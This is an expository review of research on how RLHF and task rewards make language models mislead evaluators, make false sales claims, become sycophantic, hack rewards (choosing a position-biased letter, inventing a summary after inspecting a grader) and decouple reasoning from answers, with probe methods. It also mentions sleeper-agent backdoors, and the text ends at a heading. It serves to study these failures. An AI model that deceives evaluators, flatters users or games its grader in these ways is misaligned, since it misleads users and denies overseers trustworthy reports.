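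Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. The first was question answering on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second was programming on APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model had to write a Python program that passed all of a problem's tests.

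The starting models had about 7 billion parameters. One was a version of Llama 2 that the researchers had trained to imitate answers and arguments, and the other was a version of DeepSeek-Coder that they had trained to imitate correct programs. They then optimised these models with PPO against three rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for question answering, which imitated people's evaluations of answers and arguments. The people who made those evaluations had no time limit.
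- A general reward model for question answering, which learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the outputs of two models.
- A simple check for programming, which gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers lacked enough human evaluations to train a reward model, but had noticed that people checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average.

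The programming reward is strictly a task reward, because a program computes it, but it approximates human checking fairly well. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, compared with 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

To judge the results, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers for question answering and 10 students with Python experience for programming, after a trial in which they dropped careless applicants. A reader had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. A programmer had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct decisions. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, or saw the same question twice.

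The models' correctness barely changed, but the evaluators approved more outputs and made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. It covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the rise.

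Each question had two options, so a person who guessed would be wrong half the time. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, even though they had the passage, the question and a financial incentive.

If we assume that correctness stayed exactly level, we can also work out which mistakes the evaluators added. False approvals and rejections of correct answers both raise the error rate, but false approvals raise the approval rate and rejections lower it. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6, so about 10.8 points of the extra errors were false approvals and the other 4.8 were rejections of correct answers. In programming, almost all the extra errors were false approvals.

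Error rates rose for 71 per cent of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76 per cent with the general one and 90 per cent in programming, so the results were not due to a few gullible evaluators. Lower effort does not explain them either, since readers used their full three minutes with both models and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the model after RLHF.

Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistakes. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

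Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of them, but its clearer structure let the evaluator find the fault.

### The same training with a more accurate reward

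Wen and colleagues repeated the training, but rewarded the question-answering model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Evaluators judged a random 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the original rewards. Evaluators found the question-answering model's arguments unconvincing and often said they were unsure, but they became more confident and better calibrated on programming.

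This is strong evidence that errors in the reward, not PPO alone, caused the rise in false approvals. It is weaker evidence against human feedback in particular. In programming, both rewards were automatic checks, and the harmful one used too few tests. In question answering, the "correct" answers came from groups of three to five people who had read without a time limit, so the more accurate reward also came from human judgement.

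The question-answering comparison also changed whether the argument was scored. The original reward models scored the answer and argument together, but the accurate reward scored only the answer, so it didn't train the model to argue persuasively. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from judging answers more accurately and how much from no longer rewarding persuasive arguments. An experiment that scored the arguments accurately would separate the two effects.

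The study measures how well outputs persuade evaluators, but not what answer the model computes internally. Since correctness stayed roughly level, RLHF did not on balance turn right answers into wrong ones. The models may have computed the same wrong answers as before and learned to defend them better. It is also unclear whether the question-answering model saw the passage it needed to answer correctly. The paper's summary of the training data lists the question and options as the model's inputs, but not the passage, although in one example the model picks out fragments of the text. Without the passage, the model would often have had no correct answer to conceal.

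### Facts, beliefs and claims in a simulated shop

A stronger test gives the model the relevant fact and then checks whether its claim matches. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Bullshit* with a simulated shop. An assistant has a list of features for three products, while the shopper sees only the prices and asks about a feature they require. The researchers varied whether the list recorded that feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product, with 1,200 scenarios for each.

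In one example, a shopper insists on a microwave with a quick-start button. Two of the three microwaves are listed as having the button, but the listing for the cheapest doesn't specify. Before RLHF, the assistant recommends one of the two and notes that it is unclear whether the cheapest has the button. After RLHF, it claims that all three have the button and recommends the cheapest.

The researchers tested two small Llama models before and after RLHF. The table gives the share of replies that claimed the cheapest product had the feature:

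| What the list recorded | Llama-3-8b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

The largest rises were in the unspecified cases, where the correct reply is that the list does not specify the feature. The cases in the bottom row are better evidence of a gap, because the model had the correct answer in its prompt and seldom claimed the opposite before training.

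Liang and colleagues summarised the association between facts and claims with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two categories are independent and 1 when each fully determines the other. For N replies with three kinds of fact and three kinds of claim (present, absent or uncertain),

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2N}}$$

where χ² measures how far the nine observed counts depart from those we would expect if claims ignored the facts. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269 for Llama-3-8b. The same calculation on the researchers' percentages for Llama-2-7b gives a fall from about 0.43 to 0.21, so the result holds for both models.

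Liang and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe the behaviour after RLHF as largely indifferent to the truth. Llama-3-8b still denied that the feature was present in 25.8 per cent of cases where it was absent, compared with 1.2 per cent where it was present. V also falls when a model makes one claim very often, and after RLHF the model claimed the feature was present in 83 per cent of all replies.

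#### The index and its formula

Cramér's V uses no measure of the model's beliefs. For that, Liang and colleagues built the "Bullshit Index", which takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. It compares the probability p that the model assigns to a statement with its claim y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it:

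$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs behind assertions and denials, σₚ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of assertions. An index near 0 means claims closely follow beliefs or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would, while an index near 1 means claims and beliefs are almost unrelated. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

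The index can also rise without indifference, when a model asserts statements more readily but its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it asserts a statement whenever p is above 0.5. Then r is about 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If the model lowers its threshold to 0.1, r falls to 0.52 and the index rises to 0.48, a larger increase than Liang and colleagues found.

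The laxer model would still say a feature is present when it thinks the feature is 80 per cent likely to be absent, so its claims would differ from its beliefs. The index can't separate this kind of overclaiming from real indifference. Liang and colleagues also compared the model's claims at different levels of belief, which is more informative. After RLHF, the model made positive claims more often, especially when its belief in them was low.

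They also report the index for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in other sales scenarios, but don't compare it before and after training. These figures appear to contain an error. For example, a correlation of −0.48 is listed with an index of 0.952, but the formula gives 0.52. Moving the decimal point one place to the left in each of the six correlations would make them match the reported indices.

#### Are token probabilities beliefs?

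The researchers obtained p by asking the model whether the product had the feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no, and using the token probabilities of its answer. One objection is that this answer is also an output. RLHF changes the parameters that produce it, and a model could in principle learn to slant its multiple-choice answers as it does its sales pitches.

The results partly answer this objection. After training, the model's claims were less closely related to its token probabilities. If training had simply replaced one answer with another everywhere, both would have changed in the same way and stayed as closely related as before. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

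Alternatively, the model may have learned to compute a favourable answer in sales conversations and an accurate one for multiple-choice questions. RLHF rewarded its replies to shoppers, not single-digit answers to such questions. The facts came from the product list, so the model could read them again when the researchers asked about them separately. A correct multiple-choice answer therefore shows that the trained model can still extract the fact from the list, but not that it did so while writing the misleading reply. A probe on the activations during that reply would be better evidence.

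The question also had no "unknown" option, so a model had to split its probability between yes and no even when it correctly identified that the list did not specify a feature. This makes p least informative in the unspecified scenarios, where false claims rose most.

### Real raters and simulated ones

The trained models in *Machine Bullshit* came from *RLHS* (2025), earlier work by some of the same researchers. *RLHS* separately checks how well human and AI feedback agree, which suggests that an AI model supplied at least some of the training ratings. The results may therefore reflect the effects of rewarding satisfaction in general more than the errors of human raters.

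*RLHS* also had people try the assistants. They talked to a version of Llama-3-8b, chose a product, and later decided whether to keep or return it. One version had been trained on immediate feedback, and the other on feedback that took some of the later consequences into account. The first version earned marginally higher satisfaction at first. The second did better on every measure in tests outside its training domain. This result, like Wen and colleagues' result with an accurate reward, suggests that better-informed judgements can reduce the damage.

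Liang and colleagues used a language model to label kinds of misleading language, and asked 1,200 people to check its labels. For paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, agreement among the people was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model matched their majority verdict 70 per cent of the time. The study found that paltering became more common after RLHF and that its estimated harm to buyers nearly doubled, but both findings depend on labels that people disagree about. The rise in false claims about listed features is a more reliable finding, because the researchers had set the facts about those features.

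The studies differ in who supplied the training signal and who judged the results:

| Study | Source of the training signal | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, Claude 2 | People for helpfulness, AI for harmlessness | Mostly automatic scoring |
| Wen and colleagues, question answering | Reward models of human judgements | People with a time limit |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two easy tests | People with a time limit |
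| Liang and colleagues, shop | Immediate satisfaction, probably AI ratings at least in part | AI, compared with known facts |

### Tests on newer models

Wen and colleagues' models are small and date from 2023. Later researchers have mostly compared the published training stages of open models, which is cheaper than hiring evaluators but addresses a somewhat different question. Yang and colleagues traced most of their models' sycophancy to stages before preference training. They found that preference training made two of the three models less likely to give up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user objected. The rate fell from 53.4 to 48.0 per cent in SmolLM3 and from 50.9 to 45.1 per cent in Tülu 3, but rose from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent in OLMo 3.

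These results don't contradict those of Wen and colleagues, because AI judges scored the replies and nobody measured whether wrong outputs had become more convincing to people. A model could waver less when challenged and still learn to argue more convincingly for its wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They had each model process pairs of answers, one agreeing with a user and one disagreeing, and used the average difference in activations as a direction for sycophancy. They then scored training examples by how far their activations lay along this direction. Imitation data scored about as high as preference data in SmolLM3 and higher in Tülu 3, while preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. The imitation stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference stage, and they conclude that it probably exposed the models to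 more sycophancy.

Imitation makes every example more probable, whereas preference training responds to the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, so exposure is not quite the right comparison. Yang and colleagues found that chosen replies scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data did favour the sycophantic direction. A small amount of such data might have a large effect per example. The benchmark scores, rather than the number of examples, limit how large the overall effect can have been.

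The imitation stage may also reflect human feedback. Much of its data came from leading commercial models that had undergone preference training. A new model trained on those replies may learn habits that raters rewarded, and researchers comparing the stages would then attribute those habits to imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Yao and colleagues also found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A KL penalty would normally protect the firmly held answers unless β was very small. Either the penalty was too weak to preserve the difference, or the models learned a general habit of yielding. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it also includes the imitation stage, which need not use a KL penalty.

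### Where in the model the change lies

In their one attempt to look inside their models, Wen and colleagues tried to identify bad programs from their RLHF model with a probe, and then with a small neural network. Neither did much better than guessing. A similar probe had earlier identified, almost perfectly, bad programs written by a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

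The deliberately trained model had a consistent internal difference between normal and sabotaged code, which the probe could detect. An ordinary wrong program may have no such marker, because the model may have computed nothing better. The model may also have represented the errors in a form that these classifiers missed. Their failure to detect the errors is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the correct answer, and no evidence that it had computed that its programs were wrong.

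Yang and colleagues' direction measures a model's tendency to agree, but not whether the model still represents the correct answer while agreeing. The direction can influence behaviour in at least two models. Adding it to the activations more than doubled SmolLM3's average sycophancy score, from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, and nearly doubled Tülu 3's, but barely changed OLMo 3's.

Training on human judgements can change what a model says. In the shop experiment, the trained model made claims that contradicted facts in the prompt. To locate the change, researchers would have to compare the model before and after training, checking whether they can read the correct answer from its activations as it writes the misleading reply. If the answer became unreadable after training, the change would probably lie in the earlier processing. If it remained readable and the output changed, they would still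 have to test whether the later layers used it, for instance by activation patching.

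## Experiments with rewards that are flawed by design, and the link to reward hacking

Wen and colleagues could count the wrong outputs that people accepted, but not how often the model had worked out a better answer. To count those cases, researchers need to know both the correct answer and the answer that gets the higher reward. They can know both if they build a deliberate flaw into a task's reward. When the two answers differ on a test question, researchers can see which one the model gives, and its written reasoning may show whether it had reached the correct one. No humans judge the outputs in these experiments, so the experiments can show that rewarding outputs separates them from the model's computed answers, but not that human feedback does.

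### A correct reward that fits two policies

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built the flaw into the position of the correct answer. They turned grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset into questions with four options, using GPT-4.1-mini to write wrong options that reflected common mistakes. The correct option was always A in the biased version of the 1,266 training questions, while the control version had the positions shuffled. The researchers then tested both groups of models on the same 135 new questions, with the options in random order.

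The biased version contained no wrong labels. A model could earn full reward by solving every problem or by always choosing A without reading the problems. The vault example has the same ambiguity, since even perfect labels don't determine which reporter training produces.

The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for task rewards. For each question, the model generates a group of outputs, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, give the formula (with a tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here) as

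$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This "advantage" replaces the raw reward in the policy gradient. If six of eight outputs get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0, the advantages are about 0.58 and −1.73, so training makes the six more probable and the two less probable. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

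Training had three stages. The models first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter, which was also the test format. The reward depended only on the format and the letter, not on the content of the reasoning or whether it matched the letter.

Many models learned to choose A. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82 to 31 per cent, close to chance, while its share of A answers rose from 26 to 94 per cent. The toy model would not have predicted this. In the toy model, a reward that is always right strengthens both weights equally, so a model that starts out relying on the truth continues to do so. But the toy model's two variables are equally easy to use, whereas a fixed preference for one letter is probably much easier to learn than better arithmetic.

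### Correct reasoning, wrong letter

One test question gives the prices of three juice boxes and asks how much more the third costs than the second. After biased training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly works out prices of 9 and 11 dollars and a difference of 2, but it answers A, which is 3, instead of D, which is 2.

Mishra and colleagues use the term "reasoning-answer decoupling" for cases where the written reasoning reaches the correct answer but the final output gives a different one. They measured it with a numeric check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and by having a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the share of all test questions with decoupling, averaged over training runs with different random seeds. Each cell lists the rate after shuffled training, after biased training, and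 after biased training followed by 200 further steps on shuffled questions.

| Model | Numeric check (%) | LLM judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.5 → 4.9 → 0.7 | 21.7 → 17.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 → 28.6 → 17.8 | 11.4 → 42.7 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 → 19.3 → 0.0 | 5.7 → 65.9 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 → 4.4 → 0.0 | 4.0 → 10.1 → 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 → 1.7 → 0.0 | 2.5 → 5.4 → 0.5 |
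| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0 → 2.7 → 3.0 | 14.1 → 11.1 → 9.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 → 6.2 → 0.7 | 9.3 → 22.0 → 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 → 15.6 → 1.2 | 2.2 → 29.1 → 11.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7 → 9.9 → 5.4 | 31.1 → 26.9 → 28.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.2 → 1.0 → 1.5 | 4.4 → 8.9 → 8.1 |

The two measures differ most for Qwen2.5-3B, where the numeric check counted about 26 of 135 answers as decoupled and the judge counted about 89. The check can miss correct reasoning that ends on another number, such as a restated price, and the judge may accept a sound method that ends in a wrong figure. The judge seems to overcount decoupling in weak models, since it counted 31 per cent of Gemma 3 1B's answers as decoupled after shuffled training, compared with 6 per cent for the check. The size of the effect in Qwen2.5-3B is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than three, but both measures show a large rise over the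 control.

Some of the lost accuracy may also come from worse reasoning. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time and got about 74 per cent of the questions wrong. Dividing the decoupling rates by that figure gives the share of wrong answers that followed correct reasoning, which was 39 per cent by the numeric check and 58 per cent by the judge. If the biased model had reasoned as well as the control model, which answered 67 per cent of questions correctly, that share would have been about two thirds. Both measured shares are lower, so either the model's reasoning deteriorated or both measures missed some cases.

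The effect is weak in the larger Qwen models, which kept high accuracy. This may be because, under GRPO, a model that solves nearly every problem earns the same reward for all its outputs to a question, so training hardly pushes it towards A. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B was also accurate under shuffled training and still learned the shortcut. The smallest models have low numeric rates because they seldom reach the correct number.

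The order of the stages may have helped produce the gap. The models learned to choose A while answering with only a letter, and they didn't reason before answering until the last stage. Using the final format from the start would test how much the order matters.

### Training the shortcut away

The further training on shuffled questions worked unevenly. The decoupling almost disappeared in Qwen2.5-3B, but more than half of it remained in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with large differences between runs. Llama 3.1 8B looked almost fully repaired according to the numeric check, but not according to the judge.

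The repair worked on maths questions but not always on others. Mishra and colleagues also tested with 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that was not used in training. Biased training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's share of A answers on these questions from 27 to 77 per cent. After the repair, the model still answered A about 84 per cent of the time in two of three runs.

On one prompt about careers, the biased version of the same model chose killing people for money over honest work in 84 per cent of samples when killing was option A, and never when it was option B. After the repair, the model still chose killing in 70 per cent of samples when it was option A. One prompt is not enough to support claims about a model's values, but swapping the options showed that the model was choosing by position rather than content.

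### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Decoupling is possible only if the final answer can ignore the reasoning before it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether ordinary task rewards, with no planted flaw, make models depend on what they write. They cut the reasoning short after each token and forced the model to answer. If p_k is the probability of its eventual answer after k tokens and p_T the probability after all T, their measure of causal importance is

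$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means the answer was about as probable before the reasoning as after it.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic exercises. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. A separate measure, whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the reasoning had probably contributed little.

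Reasoning with a low score can still be accurate, because a model might compute the answer in its activations and then write out the steps it used. But if the answer doesn't depend on the text, rewarding the answer doesn't train the model to keep the two in agreement.

On eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. Causal importance then reached about 0.4 during reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations. Adding causal importance to the reward also raised it, without reducing accuracy on the training tasks.

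*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models can exploit such a reward. A model can raise its truncation score by writing reasoning that is less useful and leaves the answer closer to a guess, so that any cut to the reasoning may change the answer. In experiments with Gemma 3 4B, rewarding causal importance shortened the reasoning from an average of 1,890 tokens to 316. Accuracy on new tasks was 34.2 per cent, compared with 41.8 per cent when only the answer was rewarded.

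Their alternative scrambles the order of the steps and leaves each step's content intact. For reasoning s and M scrambled versions of it, the score is

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}_j)$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer, given the question and that version of the reasoning. A high score means that the answer becomes less probable when the steps are out of order. Within each GRPO group, correct outputs with higher scores earn a bonus and correct outputs with lower scores a penalty. Incorrect outputs earn neither.

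CRoS raised accuracy on new tasks to 46.8 per cent. The researchers also planted hints in prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 32. When a hint changed the answer, the model trained with CRoS acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 34.0 per cent of the time, compared with 18.8 per cent for the answer-only reward and 20.2 per cent before training. These rates are better evidence than the score itself, because CRoS calculates ℓ with a frozen copy of the starting model. The score therefore rewards reasoning whose order matters to that copy, and the trained model might use the reasoning differently.

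The method also made the model more sycophantic. It scored 0.218 on a test with the same kinds of hint, compared with 0.139 for the answer-only reward, and was less willing to decline unanswerable questions. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more likely to carry mistakes from that reasoning into its answer.

### Reward hacking and the gap are different things

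Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended. Mishra and colleagues' models did this on the training questions if they chose A without solving the problem. Choosing A this way earned no reward on the shuffled test.

Models can also hack a score that they learn about only from the prompt. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models an MMLU question, told them that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong option, and counted choosing that option as hacking. Across the commercial models tested, including Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, this setting had one of the three highest average hacking rates out of eight settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the hacking rate across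 the eight settings rose by 32 to 170 per cent. That training relied heavily on task rewards, but some of the models also had preference-based training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

The multiple-choice test shows a gap between the model's computed answer and its output only when the model would otherwise have answered correctly, but the hacking rate counts every choice of the named option. A model might also take the grader's rule as an instruction about which answer to give.

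Either reward hacking or a gap can occur without the other:

| | Gap between reasoning and output | No such gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | A model trained with the answer always at A solves a training problem one way, slips to a wrong total in its text, and still earns the reward by choosing A | A model trained against a gullible AI judge outputs little more than "Thought Process:", which the judge accepts |
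| **No reward hacking** | Gemma 3 1B, trained on shuffled options, reasons to the correct number but picks the wrong letter | A model reasons to the correct number and picks the matching letter |

The case at top left is the juice-box habit during training, where A was always correct and the shortcut was rewarded. On the shuffled test, the same habit produces a wrong answer after correct reasoning. The case at top right comes from Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which 94 per cent of one model's outputs took that form. Those outputs contain no worked answer for the final answer to contradict. In the case at bottom left, a weak model probably just matched its number to the wrong letter. Much larger models also show decoupling without a deliberately flawed reward, including the pattern that Anthropic calls answer thrashing.

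Some cases don't fit into a single cell. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. The model noticed this, read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. The output follows from the model's reasoning if it is treated as a decision, but as a claim about an article it contradicts the model's finding that the article was missing.

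### Overoptimisation of reward models

Research on reward hacking under RLHF began with reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

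$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The curves peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N selection and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold that far, the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for selection and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

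Gao and colleagues also showed why simple noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, an extra

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold score. This is always positive, so noise of this kind wastes effort but never makes further optimisation harmful. A decline requires errors with heavier tails or errors that depend on the output in some systematic way.

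Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, and that correcting for length didn't remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

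$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

and this held with noisy preferences too. Doubling the KL budget that the data can support therefore means roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

These curves measure only the quality of the model's outputs. The gold score could fall because the model has stopped computing good answers, or because it still computes them but outputs something else.

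### From planted flaws to human error

Mishra and colleagues' shortcut worked on every training question. Human errors are partial and noisy, which might seem to make them much less dangerous. For random errors, that is largely right. If a check accepts wrong outputs at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ⁻, regardless of anything else about the output, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong outputs shrinks to

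$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

As long as J is positive, training still favours correct outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on a maths benchmark when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 per cent when none were. Other models were much less robust to reversed rewards, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 per cent of questions were reversed.

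Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more harmful. Gupta and Joshi recount arithmetic experiments from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which a check that wrongly accepted outputs containing the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under an accurate check. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

That last result is less reassuring about human feedback than it seems, because much of the randomness in RLHF is in individual votes. The reward model averages it out, so a modest bias among raters becomes a consistent bias in the reward. Reward models also have their own systematic errors, and *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and signs of confidence among the features they favour.

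Human bias doesn't make agreement score higher on every prompt, so human feedback is unlikely to produce a blanket rule like "always choose A". A narrower habit could still form if the model can recognise the prompts on which agreement does score higher. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that training with task rewards can tie a habit to a cue in the prompt. They attached an irrelevant tag to every factual question, which typically called for a web search, and to none of the maths problems. With one such tag, the trained model's rate of needless searches on a set of maths problems was 40 per cent when the tag was present and 1 per cent when it was absent.

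The experiments also differ in whether the reward covers the reasoning. Mishra and colleagues' reward did not depend on the reasoning, and the model's correct reasoning remained visible beside the wrong letter. RLHF comes close to this when raters see only the final answer. But when the reward also covers the argument, as in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, training can make the argument fit the answer. If a model trained that way still computes the correct answer, its text may not show it, and researchers would have to look in the activations.

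## Answers that can be read inside a model but do not appear in its output

Several studies have trained probes that pick out the correct answer to a question when the model's output is wrong. Some of the models had never been through RLHF, so RLHF can't explain the mismatch in those cases. A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with a concealed answer, so its success does not by itself show that a model computed one answer and output another.

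### How researchers train and test a truth probe

Suppose researchers want a probe that distinguishes true statements about geography from false ones. They run the model on a few hundred labelled statements and record its activations at one layer, often at the last token. Each statement is now represented by a list of numbers, h. Logistic regression finds weights w and an offset b that make

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

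high for true statements and low for false ones. The researchers repeat this for every layer, keep the layer that does best on a second set of statements, and report the accuracy on a third set that they have not used before.

An invented model with only two activations illustrates the limits of a high accuracy:

| Statement | True? | h₁ | h₂ | Probe's probability of "true" | Model's probability of answering "yes" |
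|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Lima is in Peru | Yes | 1 | −1 | 88% | 12% |
| Paris is in Peru | No | −1 | 1 | 12% | 88% |
| Lima is in France | No | −1 | −1 | 12% | 12% |

The probe has a weight of 2 on h₁ and 0 on h₂, and classifies all four statements correctly. The model's later layers use only h₂, so the model agrees with any statement about Paris. Setting h₁ to zero breaks the probe but does not change the model's outputs. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) likewise caution in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the property the probe detects. Activation patching can test whether the model uses it.

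The choice of wrong examples affects what the probe learns. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) describe two risks in *Inside-Out*, though they did not test how much either matters. If researchers invent the wrong answers, the model would seldom have given them itself, so the probe may learn to recognise improbable text rather than wrong answers. If researchers instead label the model's own answers, most of the correct ones will come from questions the model can answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't. The probe may then learn to recognise easy questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

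To avoid both problems, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mainly on questions that the model probably could answer. They kept questions that the model got right under greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). For each, they then sampled more answers, with a setting that made improbable tokens more likely, until they had a wrong answer to pair with the right one. They also checked for leaks between training and test questions. For example, a probe that has learned who Anna is married to has an unfair advantage on a question that asks who her husband is married to.

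Researchers must also choose which token to read. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the useful place is the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They measured their probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions put to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on the last token of the reply had an AUC of 0.71, and one on the answer itself had 0.85. The best simple measure of the model's confidence in its answer had an AUC of 0.75.

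These probes did not work as general truth detectors. Orgad and colleagues trained one on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most scored above chance, but they seldom did better than a method that used the model's output scores alone. The probes transferred better between tasks that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

### Why a probe can beat the model's own answer

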